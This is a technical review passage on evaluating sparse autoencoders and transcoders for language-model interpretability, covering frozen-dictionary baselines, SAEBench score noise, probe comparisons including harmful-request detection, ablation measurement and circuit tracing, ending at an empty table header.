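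Korznikov and colleagues accept that their artificial features occur independently, unlike real ones, but argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. It might make the task easier in one respect, because the artificial data had one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs they trained on Gemma 2 2B mostly had far fewer active features per dimension (one for every 14 at an L0 of 160). TopK's near-perfect score shows that recovery was possible in the simpler setting, so the density of active features alone can't explain why the other SAEs failed there.

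They found the same ranking on *SynthSAEBench*, which has correlated features. With k = 20, the average best cosine similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31–0.44 for the others. TopK's advantage disappeared when Korznikov and colleagues moved to Gemma's activations, so this isn't a strong reason to prefer it on a real model. But the synthetic results are strong evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well even when most of its features are wrong.

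### Three partly frozen dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to compare trained SAEs with three versions whose learning was partly restricted. Most of their results come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where every version had 73,728 features and used the same training text.

1. Frozen decoder: they draw random decoder directions, never change them, and train the encoder to make the best use of them.
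2. Soft-frozen decoder: they start from random directions and train everything, but after each step they push back any decoder direction whose cosine with its starting point has fallen below 0.8.
3. Frozen encoder: they fix random encoder rows, which largely determine what each feature responds to, and train only the thresholds and the decoder.

They then gave all the dictionaries the same tests. For interpretability, they scored written descriptions much as Paulo and Belrose had, with random guessing again scoring 0.5. For sparse probing, they picked the single feature that best separated texts with a concept, such as a particular profession, from texts without it, and measured how accurately it classified them. For causal editing, they replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the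 language spoken there. The editing score averages success on the target fact and on the facts that should stay the same.

According to the abstract, the frozen baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability versus 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 versus 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing. Each baseline score comes from whichever baseline did best on that test. In the full results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, no single baseline stayed close to the trained SAEs on every test.

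| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a non-significant difference doesn't show that two dictionaries are equally good.

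The editing scores also need to be compared with a baseline of about 0.5, which an edit that changed nothing would score by failing on the target fact and succeeding on all the others. At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, every dictionary, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The test detected almost no successful editing there, so the similar scores are little evidence of how the dictionaries compare. At layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above the baseline, while the frozen decoder scored only 0.05 above it.

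### How random the soft-frozen dictionary is

The soft-frozen decoder did best on interpretability and editing, but it isn't very random. A description score depends on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and here the encoder trains freely. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. The score therefore does fall when firing patterns are random, but 30% is still a high share of plausible descriptions for features that weren't trained to detect anything.

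The decoder can also learn to a limited extent. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random starting direction having a cosine of 0.8 with a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still turn enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept orthogonal to that starting direction. A cosine of 0.6 is far higher than chance would give in 2,304 dimensions.

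Their results with tighter limits partly answer this objection. The second column below follows from the geometry, and the others are their measurements.

| Minimum cosine with start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular concept | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Even at the tightest limit, the dictionary kept most of its editing score. A dictionary can evidently do well on this test without any single decoder direction closely matching a concept, perhaps because the edit can combine many features.

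Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design because they suspected that ordinary SAEs also barely move their decoder directions. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to where they started. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) suggests that the directions move later, since the median cosine between final and starting directions in a freely trained SAE was only 0.23. In the same study's ablation test, which switches features off and measures the effect, the trained dictionary scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one but only 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one. This smaller advantage also depended on how tightly the soft-frozen decoder was held to its starting directions.

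### Weak dictionaries or weak scores?

The frozen baselines' results could mean that trained dictionaries learn little, or that the scores don't measure what they learn. In the first version of their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues took the first view, concluding that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the current version, they conclude only that the metrics can't show that features are meaningful, and they describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgment of SAEs.

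Other results from 2026 support the narrower conclusion. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used clinical trial protocols to predict whether trials would be completed. A classifier built on SAE features was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than one built on a random dictionary, with an uncertainty range of −1.2 to +4.9, so there may be no difference. The paper also used half the trials to choose the single feature that best matched each trial attribute, then tested that feature on the other half. Random directions had an average F1 of 0.22, and the SAE's features scored 0.18 higher. Training had made individual features more meaningful, although it had little measurable effect on the accuracy of the overall prediction.

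*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used controls matched for how often they fire, because a control that rarely fires is easy to beat. In one run on two Pythia models, 600 selected features scored 0.46 on a follow-up test, while their matched controls scored 0.07.

The probing score can also register large differences between dictionaries. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changed the encoder to compare directions by angle instead of dot product, which also depends on the activation's length. One-feature probing accuracy rose from 0.67 to about 0.81, a much larger gain than the 0.03 between trained and frozen dictionaries, while reconstruction barely changed. A frozen dictionary with the new encoder might improve too, so a supplier who reports such a gain should include that control. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that the benchmark scores are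 noisy, so small gaps need extra caution.

These results show that trained dictionaries usually learn something random ones lack, and that several popular scores detect it poorly. They don't show that most of what a dictionary learns is correct, and the synthetic test gives strong reason not to assume it is. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test transcoders, so the size of the gaps there is unknown.

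Suppliers are best placed to run the frozen baselines, since each one takes as long to train as an ordinary SAE. Users of a downloaded dictionary can run a control that needs no training. They replace the encoder rows with random directions, set each threshold so that the random feature fires as often as the one it replaces, and repeat the whole search. The number of candidates has to stay the same because the best score from a larger search is more likely to be high by chance. If 73,728 features each labeled 100 examples at random, the best would typically get about 71 right. On 100 new examples, that same feature would get about 50 right, so the examples used to choose a feature can't also be used to score it.

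### Harmful intent and the linear probe

A dictionary that beats a random one may still be less useful than a simpler tool. The usual comparison is a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations without a dictionary. It scores an activation x as w · x + b, where the weights w and the constant b are learned during training.

In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team used probes to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected a linear probe to outperform SAE features on familiar data because it learns from labels. They expected SAE features to do better on new kinds of data, since a classifier restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

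They trained on 4,046 examples and tested generalisation on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, wording designed to get past a model's safety training. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only for a task such as counting its words. The generalisation set used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that weren't in the training set.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. The best single SAE feature did worse, though it sometimes came close after the team trained the SAEs further on chats. Classifiers with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy on new data than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team had expected.

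Part of the problem was that the SAE failed to reconstruct some information. The team trained another linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the activations. Its score dropped by only about 0.002 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on the new data. If those figures are AUROC, the share of harmful–harmless pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from about one in 1,000 to one in 20. A user who tested only on familiar data would hardly have noticed the loss.

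The SAEs had also helped the linear probe. An early search found a feature for question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks and generalised worse.

### SAE probes on 113 tasks

A single task could happen to suit linear probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested 113 yes-or-no classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They used Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

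They asked whether a researcher who already had five standard methods would gain by adding SAE probes. For each task, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data, and only that method's score on separate test data counts. If an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and logistic regression scores 0.90, the researcher uses the SAE probe, whatever its test score. This prevents the SAE from getting credit for a lucky test result.

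With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which interpretable features might help more. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and mislabeled up to half the examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

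They also did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so its description needed the words "in English".

Another experiment shows how the choice of control can make SAE probes look more successful than they are. The original SAE probes used only the last token and won on 2.2% of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, taking each feature's highest value across the passage raised the win rate to 19.6%, but the competing methods still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let those methods use the whole passage too, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

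The most favourable result for SAEs involved a dataset with wrong labels. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset labelled as grammatical. Votes from three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had been trained on the wrong labels. However, researchers could also use logistic regression to find the mislabelled sentences, so they didn't need an SAE for this.

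### Whether newer dictionaries close the gap

Work from 2026 has narrowed some gaps but has not overturned these results. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a design that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's probing tests but improved only slightly on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. A supplier who reports only the SAEBench result would therefore overstate the improvement.

Poor labels in the real datasets don't explain the gap either. On *SynthSAEBench*, where researchers know when each true feature is active, linear probes had an average F1 of 0.97 and the best SAE had about 0.88. The probes were trained on two million activations with perfect labels, which most users won't have.

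SAEs have done better at steering, which means changing a model's output by adjusting its activations. At first they lost to simple methods on a benchmark called AxBench. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to select and name the features, which brought SAEs close to the benchmark's reference result from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. This shows that the dictionaries contained useful directions that earlier selection methods had missed, but a user with the same labels could also train a probe.

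*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both linear probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when there are more concepts than dimensions. In its artificial data, further training of a TopK SAE's decoder raised the recovery score from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. A random dictionary started at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level. The SAE had learned much of the right structure, even though its features weren't good enough to use without further training.

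### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Linear probes can only detect concepts that someone has thought of and labelled. Dictionaries need no labels, so their supporters argue that they are mainly useful for suggesting concepts nobody was looking for. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature is a good example, because the researchers hadn't set out to find a persona.

In a discussion of the DeepMind report, interpretability researcher Marks argued that the probing tests didn't measure what many people wanted from SAEs, because even a dictionary that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but the large one suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept. The team member also accepted that most of the promising uses were in discovery.

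If an SAE does worse than a probe at detecting harmful intent, that is good evidence that the SAE lacks a clean feature for it, and a user should not rely on the SAE's features to monitor requests for it. The result is only weak evidence about whether the SAE could help someone discover something unexpected, because a dictionary can miss many concepts and still be useful for discovery.

Marks also described a use between detection and discovery. A classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may partly rely on gender. A user who can recognise the gender features in a dictionary can switch them off without examples labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and Marks accepted this as a sign that the task was easier than expected.

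Discoveries made with an SAE need controls for the same reason. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. They could have learned this from a linear probe, which was most active on punctuation when run over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text. A fair test would mix candidate findings from the dictionary with those from neurons and random directions, hide the source of each, and count how many from each source are confirmed on new data.

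## SAEBench and ablation scores: how reliable the tests are

A user who can't run such controls will probably choose between dictionaries by their published scores. Many of these scores come from SAEBench, which Chanin calls the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. Others come from ablation, which means switching features off. Two audits in 2026 found that some of these scores are too noisy to distinguish similar dictionaries, and that a few don't track quality at all.

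### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe eight kinds of test, and the suite has since gained a ninth, sae-probes.

- Reconstruction: the usual measures of error and loss, along with L0.
- Automated interpretability: the usual description score, for 1,000 live features with 14 test passages each.
- Sparse probing: classification with the best one, two or five features, on 35 tasks from five datasets.
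- sae-probes: the same idea applied to Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks.
- RAVEL: the Paris-to-Tokyo editing test, whose two halves are called "cause" (the target fact) and "isolation" (the other facts).
- Feature absorption: how often a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over, as when "starts with S" stays silent on the word "short".
- Unlearning: whether forcing some features to negative values makes the model fail questions about dangerous biology but still answer others.
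- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): whether switching off a few features removes a misleading cue from a classifier.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): whether switching off one class's features damages the classifier for that class and spares the rest.

SCR automates the removal of gender from a classifier of professions. The software trains the classifier on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, switches off the features most closely tied to gender, and tests the result on biographies with all four combinations:

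SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If ablation raises accuracy from 60% to 74%, and an unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 14 ÷ 35, or 0.40. TPP is the difference between two drops in accuracy. If switching off the features for accountants lowers the accountant classifier's accuracy by 12 percentage points and that of the other classifiers by an average of 3, the score is 0.09.

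A flaw in an SAE can improve its score. In an earlier web post, also called *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported low feature absorption in ReLU SAEs. After they improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the highest absorption of all, and they now think that dead features produced the earlier result.

### Scoring one dictionary five times

Karvonen and colleagues wanted every score to be reproducible. A fixed random seed achieves that but hides how much the score would change with another seed. In May 2026 Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its tests, leaving out reconstruction, absorption and unlearning. He ran each test five times on the same SAE with different seeds, so any variation came from the test. The SAE was from Gemma Scope, with about 65,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

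Let s be the standard deviation of the five scores. The difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of s√2. If s were known exactly, a difference of 1.96 times that would be significant at the 95% level. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the multiplier rises to 2.78:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For automated interpretability, s is 0.004, so two dictionaries' scores have to differ by at least 0.016 before one run of each can distinguish them. For TPP with 50 features, s is 0.021 and the threshold is 0.083. The average score on that test was 0.094, so a dictionary would need to score almost twice that to be distinguished from an average one.

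Chanin also scored a narrower Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features from the same layer. The table compares the two as if each score came from a single run.

| Score | 65,000 features | 16,000 features | Difference | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.756 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
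| Sparse probing, five features | 0.852 | 0.871 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.820 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.706 | 0.696 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| SCR, ten features | 0.174 | 0.287 | 0.113 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.083 |

The wider SAE has better descriptions, and the narrower one is better at five-feature sparse probing and SCR. The gaps in sae-probes, one-feature probing and TPP could be noise. The RAVEL result depends on which SAE's s is used to set the threshold. The narrower SAE varied more (s = 0.003), and using its value would raise the threshold to 0.012 and make the gap unreliable. Chanin recommends recalculating the threshold for the SAE in question when a comparison is close.

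By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to 2.27s, and averaging five lowers it to 1.46s. The paper gives these as 1.6s and 1.0s, which is too low. The scores in the table are five-run averages, so the threshold for sae-probes is about 0.003 and the gap of 0.006 is real, though very small.

These thresholds account only for randomness in the test. Retraining either SAE with a different seed could change its scores by more than the thresholds.

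### Comparing scores with known features

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, with five designs at seven sparsity levels, on the artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*, which contain 16,384 known features. He also built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so he couldn't check them this way.

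True quality here is the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions after one-to-one matching. The table shows the rank correlation between true quality and each score. A correlation of 1 means the score ranks the SAEs correctly, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed. Probing used 1 or 16 features, and the ablation tests switched off 10 or 500.

| Test | Few features | Many features |
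|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single true features | +0.70 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of true features | +0.48 | +0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.60 |
| TPP, on features the SAEs should lack | +0.42 | +0.71 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.64 |

Each SAE had only 4,096 features, so Chanin assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common true features. Tasks about the remaining true features served as a negative control, since a good score should not track SAE quality on those tasks. TPP tracked quality more closely on the remaining features than on the ones the SAEs were expected to learn.

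A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR with ten features, although that metric's result in the table looks respectable. Across three variants of the artificial data, the correlation between SCR and quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Chanin trained only five SAEs per variant, so these correlations are rough.

Sparse probing has a milder weakness, in that it can identify a poor SAE but hardly separates the better ones. With 16 features, nearly every SAE classified single true features with over 99% accuracy, although true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

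### Following scores during training

A dictionary should improve as it trains, so a useful score should rise. Chanin trained four very different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 27 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and the RAVEL average all improved. TPP with 50 or more features fell for all four SAEs. SCR with ten features fell for two of them, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, so a supplier relying on SCR might have stopped training early.

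He also compared the spread between the four SAEs with the variation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14 for squared error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, and only 1.8 for automated interpretability. The RAVEL cause and isolation scores had ratios of 1.0 and 0.7, so choosing the best SAE by either score was about as reliable as choosing at random.

Suppliers usually compare dictionaries that are much more alike. Chanin therefore trained four variants of one Matryoshka design, with three training seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably detected any difference between the variants: four basic measures of reconstruction and live features, sae-probes with one and five features, and the RAVEL average. On one-feature sparse probing, a different variant scored best for each training seed. If the winners were picked at random, all three would differ 38% of the time, so this result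 illustrates the noise but isn't separate evidence of it.

### Why SCR and TPP fail and sae-probes does best

Chanin documents these failures without fully explaining them. One likely cause is that SCR and TPP switch off a fixed number of features. In the artificial SCR tasks, a perfect dictionary represents the misleading cue with one or two features, so switching off ten removes at least eight others that the classifier may need. A worse dictionary that spreads the cue over ten features can therefore score higher. The scores also depend on how the software trains the classifier. When Chanin changed the batch size from 16 to 64, the correlation between SCR and quality fell from 0.79 to 0.54. Another problem is that TPP scores with ten features are close to zero, averaging 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010.

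Karvonen and colleagues described SCR as one of their clearer tests, with Matryoshka and similar designs ahead by 30–40%. A gap that large may reflect a real difference, given the correlation of +0.65, but users can't tell when to trust it. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) still includes SCR and TPP with 20 features among its five measures. *Aligned Training* (2026) also uses SCR, to assess whether its features are useful as well as accurate, and reports an advantage on Gemma 2 2B only above an L0 of about 110. Given the audit, the SCR results in both papers are weak evidence.

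sae-probes is steadier mainly because it averages over 113 datasets instead of five. If each dataset contributed independent noise of similar size, the spread would shrink by a factor of √(113 ÷ 5), or about 4.8. With one feature, it fell from 0.009 to 0.001. With five features the gain was smaller, from 0.003 to 0.002. sae-probes also chooses the strength of each classifier's sparsity penalty by cross-validation, so the result depends less on one arbitrary setting.

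But sae-probes doesn't test the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so each feature fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

| SAE | sae-probes | Automated interpretability | RAVEL, average | SCR, ten features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights, same L0 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

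A user who wants to detect a concept can accept a test of the encoder alone. A user who wants to edit or steer the model also needs reconstruction figures and the RAVEL average, which depend on the decoder. Like the frozen baselines, the last row is a point of comparison, showing that a random dictionary scores 0.745 on sae-probes.

### Where to measure the effect of a feature

Ablation tests the decoder more directly. To switch off feature i at one token, researchers subtract what it adds to the activation and measure how much the next-token predictions change:

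x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

Here zᵢ is the feature's value and dᵢ is its decoder direction. A feature fires on many tokens, and researchers usually measure the effect at the token where it fires most strongly. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (August 2026), Noël points out that the choice of token therefore depends on the dictionary.

A feature's ablation scores can differ between two dictionaries even when switching it off has the same effect at every token in both. This is because the usual method measures the effect only at the token where the feature fires hardest. Suppose that switching off a feature has an effect of 0.8 at one token and 0.2 at another in both dictionaries. If the feature fires hardest at the first token in one dictionary and at the second token in the other, its scores will be 0.8 and 0.2.

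To measure how often this happens, Noël trained six TopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They started from the same weights, so that a given feature number began as the same direction in each, and saw the same 12 million tokens. They differed in one or two settings:

- one had an ordinary, freely trained decoder
- two had soft-frozen decoders, with minimum cosines of 0.80 and 0.90
- one had a learning rate ten times lower
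- one had k = 41 instead of 82
- one saw the text in a different order

Noël repeated the design on Gemma 3 1B. On 384 passages, a feature's strongest activation fell on the same token in any two dictionaries 13.9% of the time for Gemma 2 and 11.3% for Gemma 3. For Gemma 2, choosing randomly among the tokens where the feature fires would give 3.5%. Agreement fell with more text because there were more candidate tokens. On Gemma 2, it dropped from 18.1% with 96 passages to 10.0% with 1,536.

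Noël then split the variance in measured effects into parts, including an interaction term that captures how much the dictionaries disagree about which features matter. The interaction was 7.6% of the variance for Gemma 2 and 11.9% for Gemma 3 when Noël measured effects at each dictionary's own strongest tokens. It fell to 0.0% and 2.4% when Noël measured the same features at tokens where all six dictionaries fire. The method rounds negative estimates up to zero, so 0.0% means the interaction was too small to detect.

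The result for Gemma 2 is solid within this design, since a different rule for choosing the shared tokens again gave 0.0%. For Gemma 3, the other rule gave 6.3%, so the fall was only about half as large. The comparison covers only 93 features in one model and 53 in the other, because the rest did not fire at enough common tokens. The excluded features tended to be those whose strongest tokens varied most, so the problem may be larger for them.

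The interaction accounted for a modest share of the variance even before the correction. In an earlier analysis with 96 passages, 67.4% of the variance was between tokens for the same feature in the same dictionary. This figure matters more to a user with only one dictionary, because measuring a feature's effect on a single token gives little information about its usual effect.

Noël also checked six of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. For features with closely matching directions, pairs of SAEs agreed on the strongest token 30–48% of the time. Among near-duplicates, with a cosine above 0.9, agreement reached at most 60%. Noël's short training runs therefore don't fully explain the disagreement. Noël argues that no public suite has the shared starting weights needed to test the correction, but Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width might have them, because they share a seed.

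### Noël's reporting rules and survey

Noël proposes four rules for anyone who publishes an ablation effect.

1. State which token the measurement used, and how many tokens per feature.
2. Divide the effect by the size of the change to the activation. In one comparison, rare features had 0.68 times the effect of matched features from an untrained dictionary. After this correction, the same features had 1.69 times the effect.
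3. Leave out special tokens and check the explained variance. Including the start marker changed one Gemma Scope SAE's explained variance from 0.86 to −3.5.
4. Give the range of results across reasonable training choices, not one comparison between a trained dictionary and a baseline.

Noël also surveyed how five papers, including those by Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues, described their ablations. The survey's table lists an ablation position for only one paper, by Templeton and colleagues, who used a single hand-picked token. It lists no paper as correcting for the size of the change.

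The survey shows that readers can't reproduce or compare those effects from the sections Noël reviewed. The researchers may have applied controls without describing them, and their conclusions may still be correct. Five papers are too few to estimate how common the omission is. Noël made the same omission in an earlier draft and withdrew that draft's main conclusion after measuring at shared tokens.

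### Which published scores to use

Published SAEBench scores are at least repeatable. When Chanin rescored the narrower Gemma Scope SAE, his averages were within 0.012 of the published figures, except for SCR with 500 features, which differed by 0.042. A user comparing two dictionaries can therefore use some published scores without rerunning the tests, if both dictionaries come from the same layer of the same model and the test settings match.

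| Published score | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Use it, if the test text was also the same |
| sae-probes | Use it for differences above 0.004 (one feature) or 0.008 (five) |
| RAVEL, average | Use it for differences above about 0.01 |
| Automated interpretability | Use it for differences above 0.016, with a random control |
| Sparse probing, five features | Use it for differences above about 0.015 |
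| Sparse probing, one feature | Rerun with several seeds, or use sae-probes |
| RAVEL, cause or isolation alone | Rerun with several seeds, or use the average |
| SCR and TPP | Disregard |
| Absorption and unlearning | Treat as unaudited |
| Effect of ablating one feature | Rerun at several tokens |

Rerunning SCR or TPP would make the number more precise but not a better measure of quality. Rerunning an ablation test does help, because the user can pick several tokens where the feature fires in both dictionaries, divide each effect by the size of the change, and report the spread as well as the median. Both audits tested only SAEs, so a transcoder user has no published thresholds and would need five runs to calculate their own.

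## Thirteen open transcoders compared with the neurons they replace

Neither audit covered transcoders, although researchers use them for some of the most ambitious claims about language models. Most people who download a set of transcoders want to trace a circuit, a feature-by-feature account of how the model gets from its prompt to its next word. The set has a transcoder for every layer, and one weak transcoder can distort the whole account.

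### How circuit tracing works

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method of replacing each MLP with its transcoder and an error term. The software also freezes the attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others) and the divisors in the normalisation steps at the values they had on the prompt. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error terms, so the software can calculate every contribution exactly. The result is an attribution graph from the prompt to the predicted word. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another.

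In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the graph linked the two cities through features for Texas. To test this account, they suppressed the Texas features and boosted features for California. The top answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model seems to work out the state first.

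### The replacement model and the replacement score

The replacement model is the language model with a transcoder in place of every MLP and no error terms. Users can compare its predictions with the original model's. A traced graph includes the error terms, so its output always matches, and it needs a different measure, the replacement score. The definition in Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, starts by dividing the size of each contribution to a node by the total size of all contributions to that node:

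share(u, v) = |contribution of u to v| ÷ Σ |contributions to v|

The weight of a path is the product of the shares along it. The replacement score is the total weight of all paths from the prompt's tokens to the predicted word. Every path starts at either a token or an error term, so one minus the score is the share of influence that starts at error terms.

Suppose the predicted word gets 50% of its input from feature A, 30% from feature B and 20% from an error term. A gets 70% of its input from the prompt and 30% from errors, while B gets 60% from the prompt and 40% from errors. The replacement score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.53. Errors account for the other 47% of the influence, with 20% coming directly from the error term and 27% coming through A and B.

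The completeness score is more lenient. For each node, it takes the share of its input that doesn't come directly from errors, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes that influence the prediction more. In the example, the weighted average over the predicted word and the two features is 0.74.

Zhuo and colleagues calculated both scores for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the outputs of later MLPs as well as their own. They trained four designs on Qwen3 8B and traced the same 100 prompts with each. L0 here counts active features across all 36 layers.

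| Design | L0 | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The completeness scores all look good and hardly differ. The replacement scores are much lower because errors build up along a path. If each of five steps is 90% explained, the whole path is 59% explained (0.9⁵). JumpReLU had the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its extra active features, which give influence more paths that avoid the error terms. Replacement scores, like reconstruction figures, are hard to compare without the L0.

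### Why a weak transcoder does more harm than a weak SAE

Someone interpreting a single SAE feature can test it on text with and without the concept. If the feature fails, only claims about that feature are affected. A circuit in Gemma 3 4B depends on 34 transcoders, and a gap in one changes the apparent causes of whatever comes later. If a middle layer's transcoder had no feature for Texas, the influence of Texas would pass through an error term, and the rest of the graph might show Dallas leading straight to Austin. A reader could wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the pair.

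Interventions like the one with California can't reveal a feature that the transcoder lacks. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from error terms.

A transcoder can also mislead when its error is small, because it may produce nearly the same output as the MLP by a different calculation. The graph then describes the transcoder's calculation rather than the MLP's. This matters less for an SAE feature used as a detector, which only has to fire on the right text. Researchers can compare transcoders with the MLP's neurons to find out how closely they follow its calculation.

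### When a feature is a neuron

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 open transcoders with the neurons they replace. Six came from Gemma Scope 2 and four from the Qwen-3 collection. The other three were for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B.

These models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers:

a = σ(g · x) × (u · x)

The vectors g and u are learned. The function σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero. Suppose g is (1, 0) and u is (0, 1). The input (3, 3) gives about 9, (3, −3) gives about −9, and (−3, 3) gives almost nothing. The neuron therefore responds strongly along two directions, g + u and g − u. Shabalin and Piotrowski count these as two units, each with its own input direction. Both write along the neuron's output direction, with opposite signs.

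They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder row and decoder direction both match those of the same neuron with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 in some results and 0.7 in others. Both thresholds are far above chance, since the Gemma 3 4B neuron closest to a random direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with it.

The table gives the share of features that are neuron features, and the share of all feature activations that come from them. The two middle columns use a minimum cosine of 0.6 at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The last two columns use a minimum cosine of 0.7 and average over the second half of the layers.

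| Transcoder | Dictionary, 0.6 | Activations, 0.6 | Dictionary, 0.7 | Activations, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
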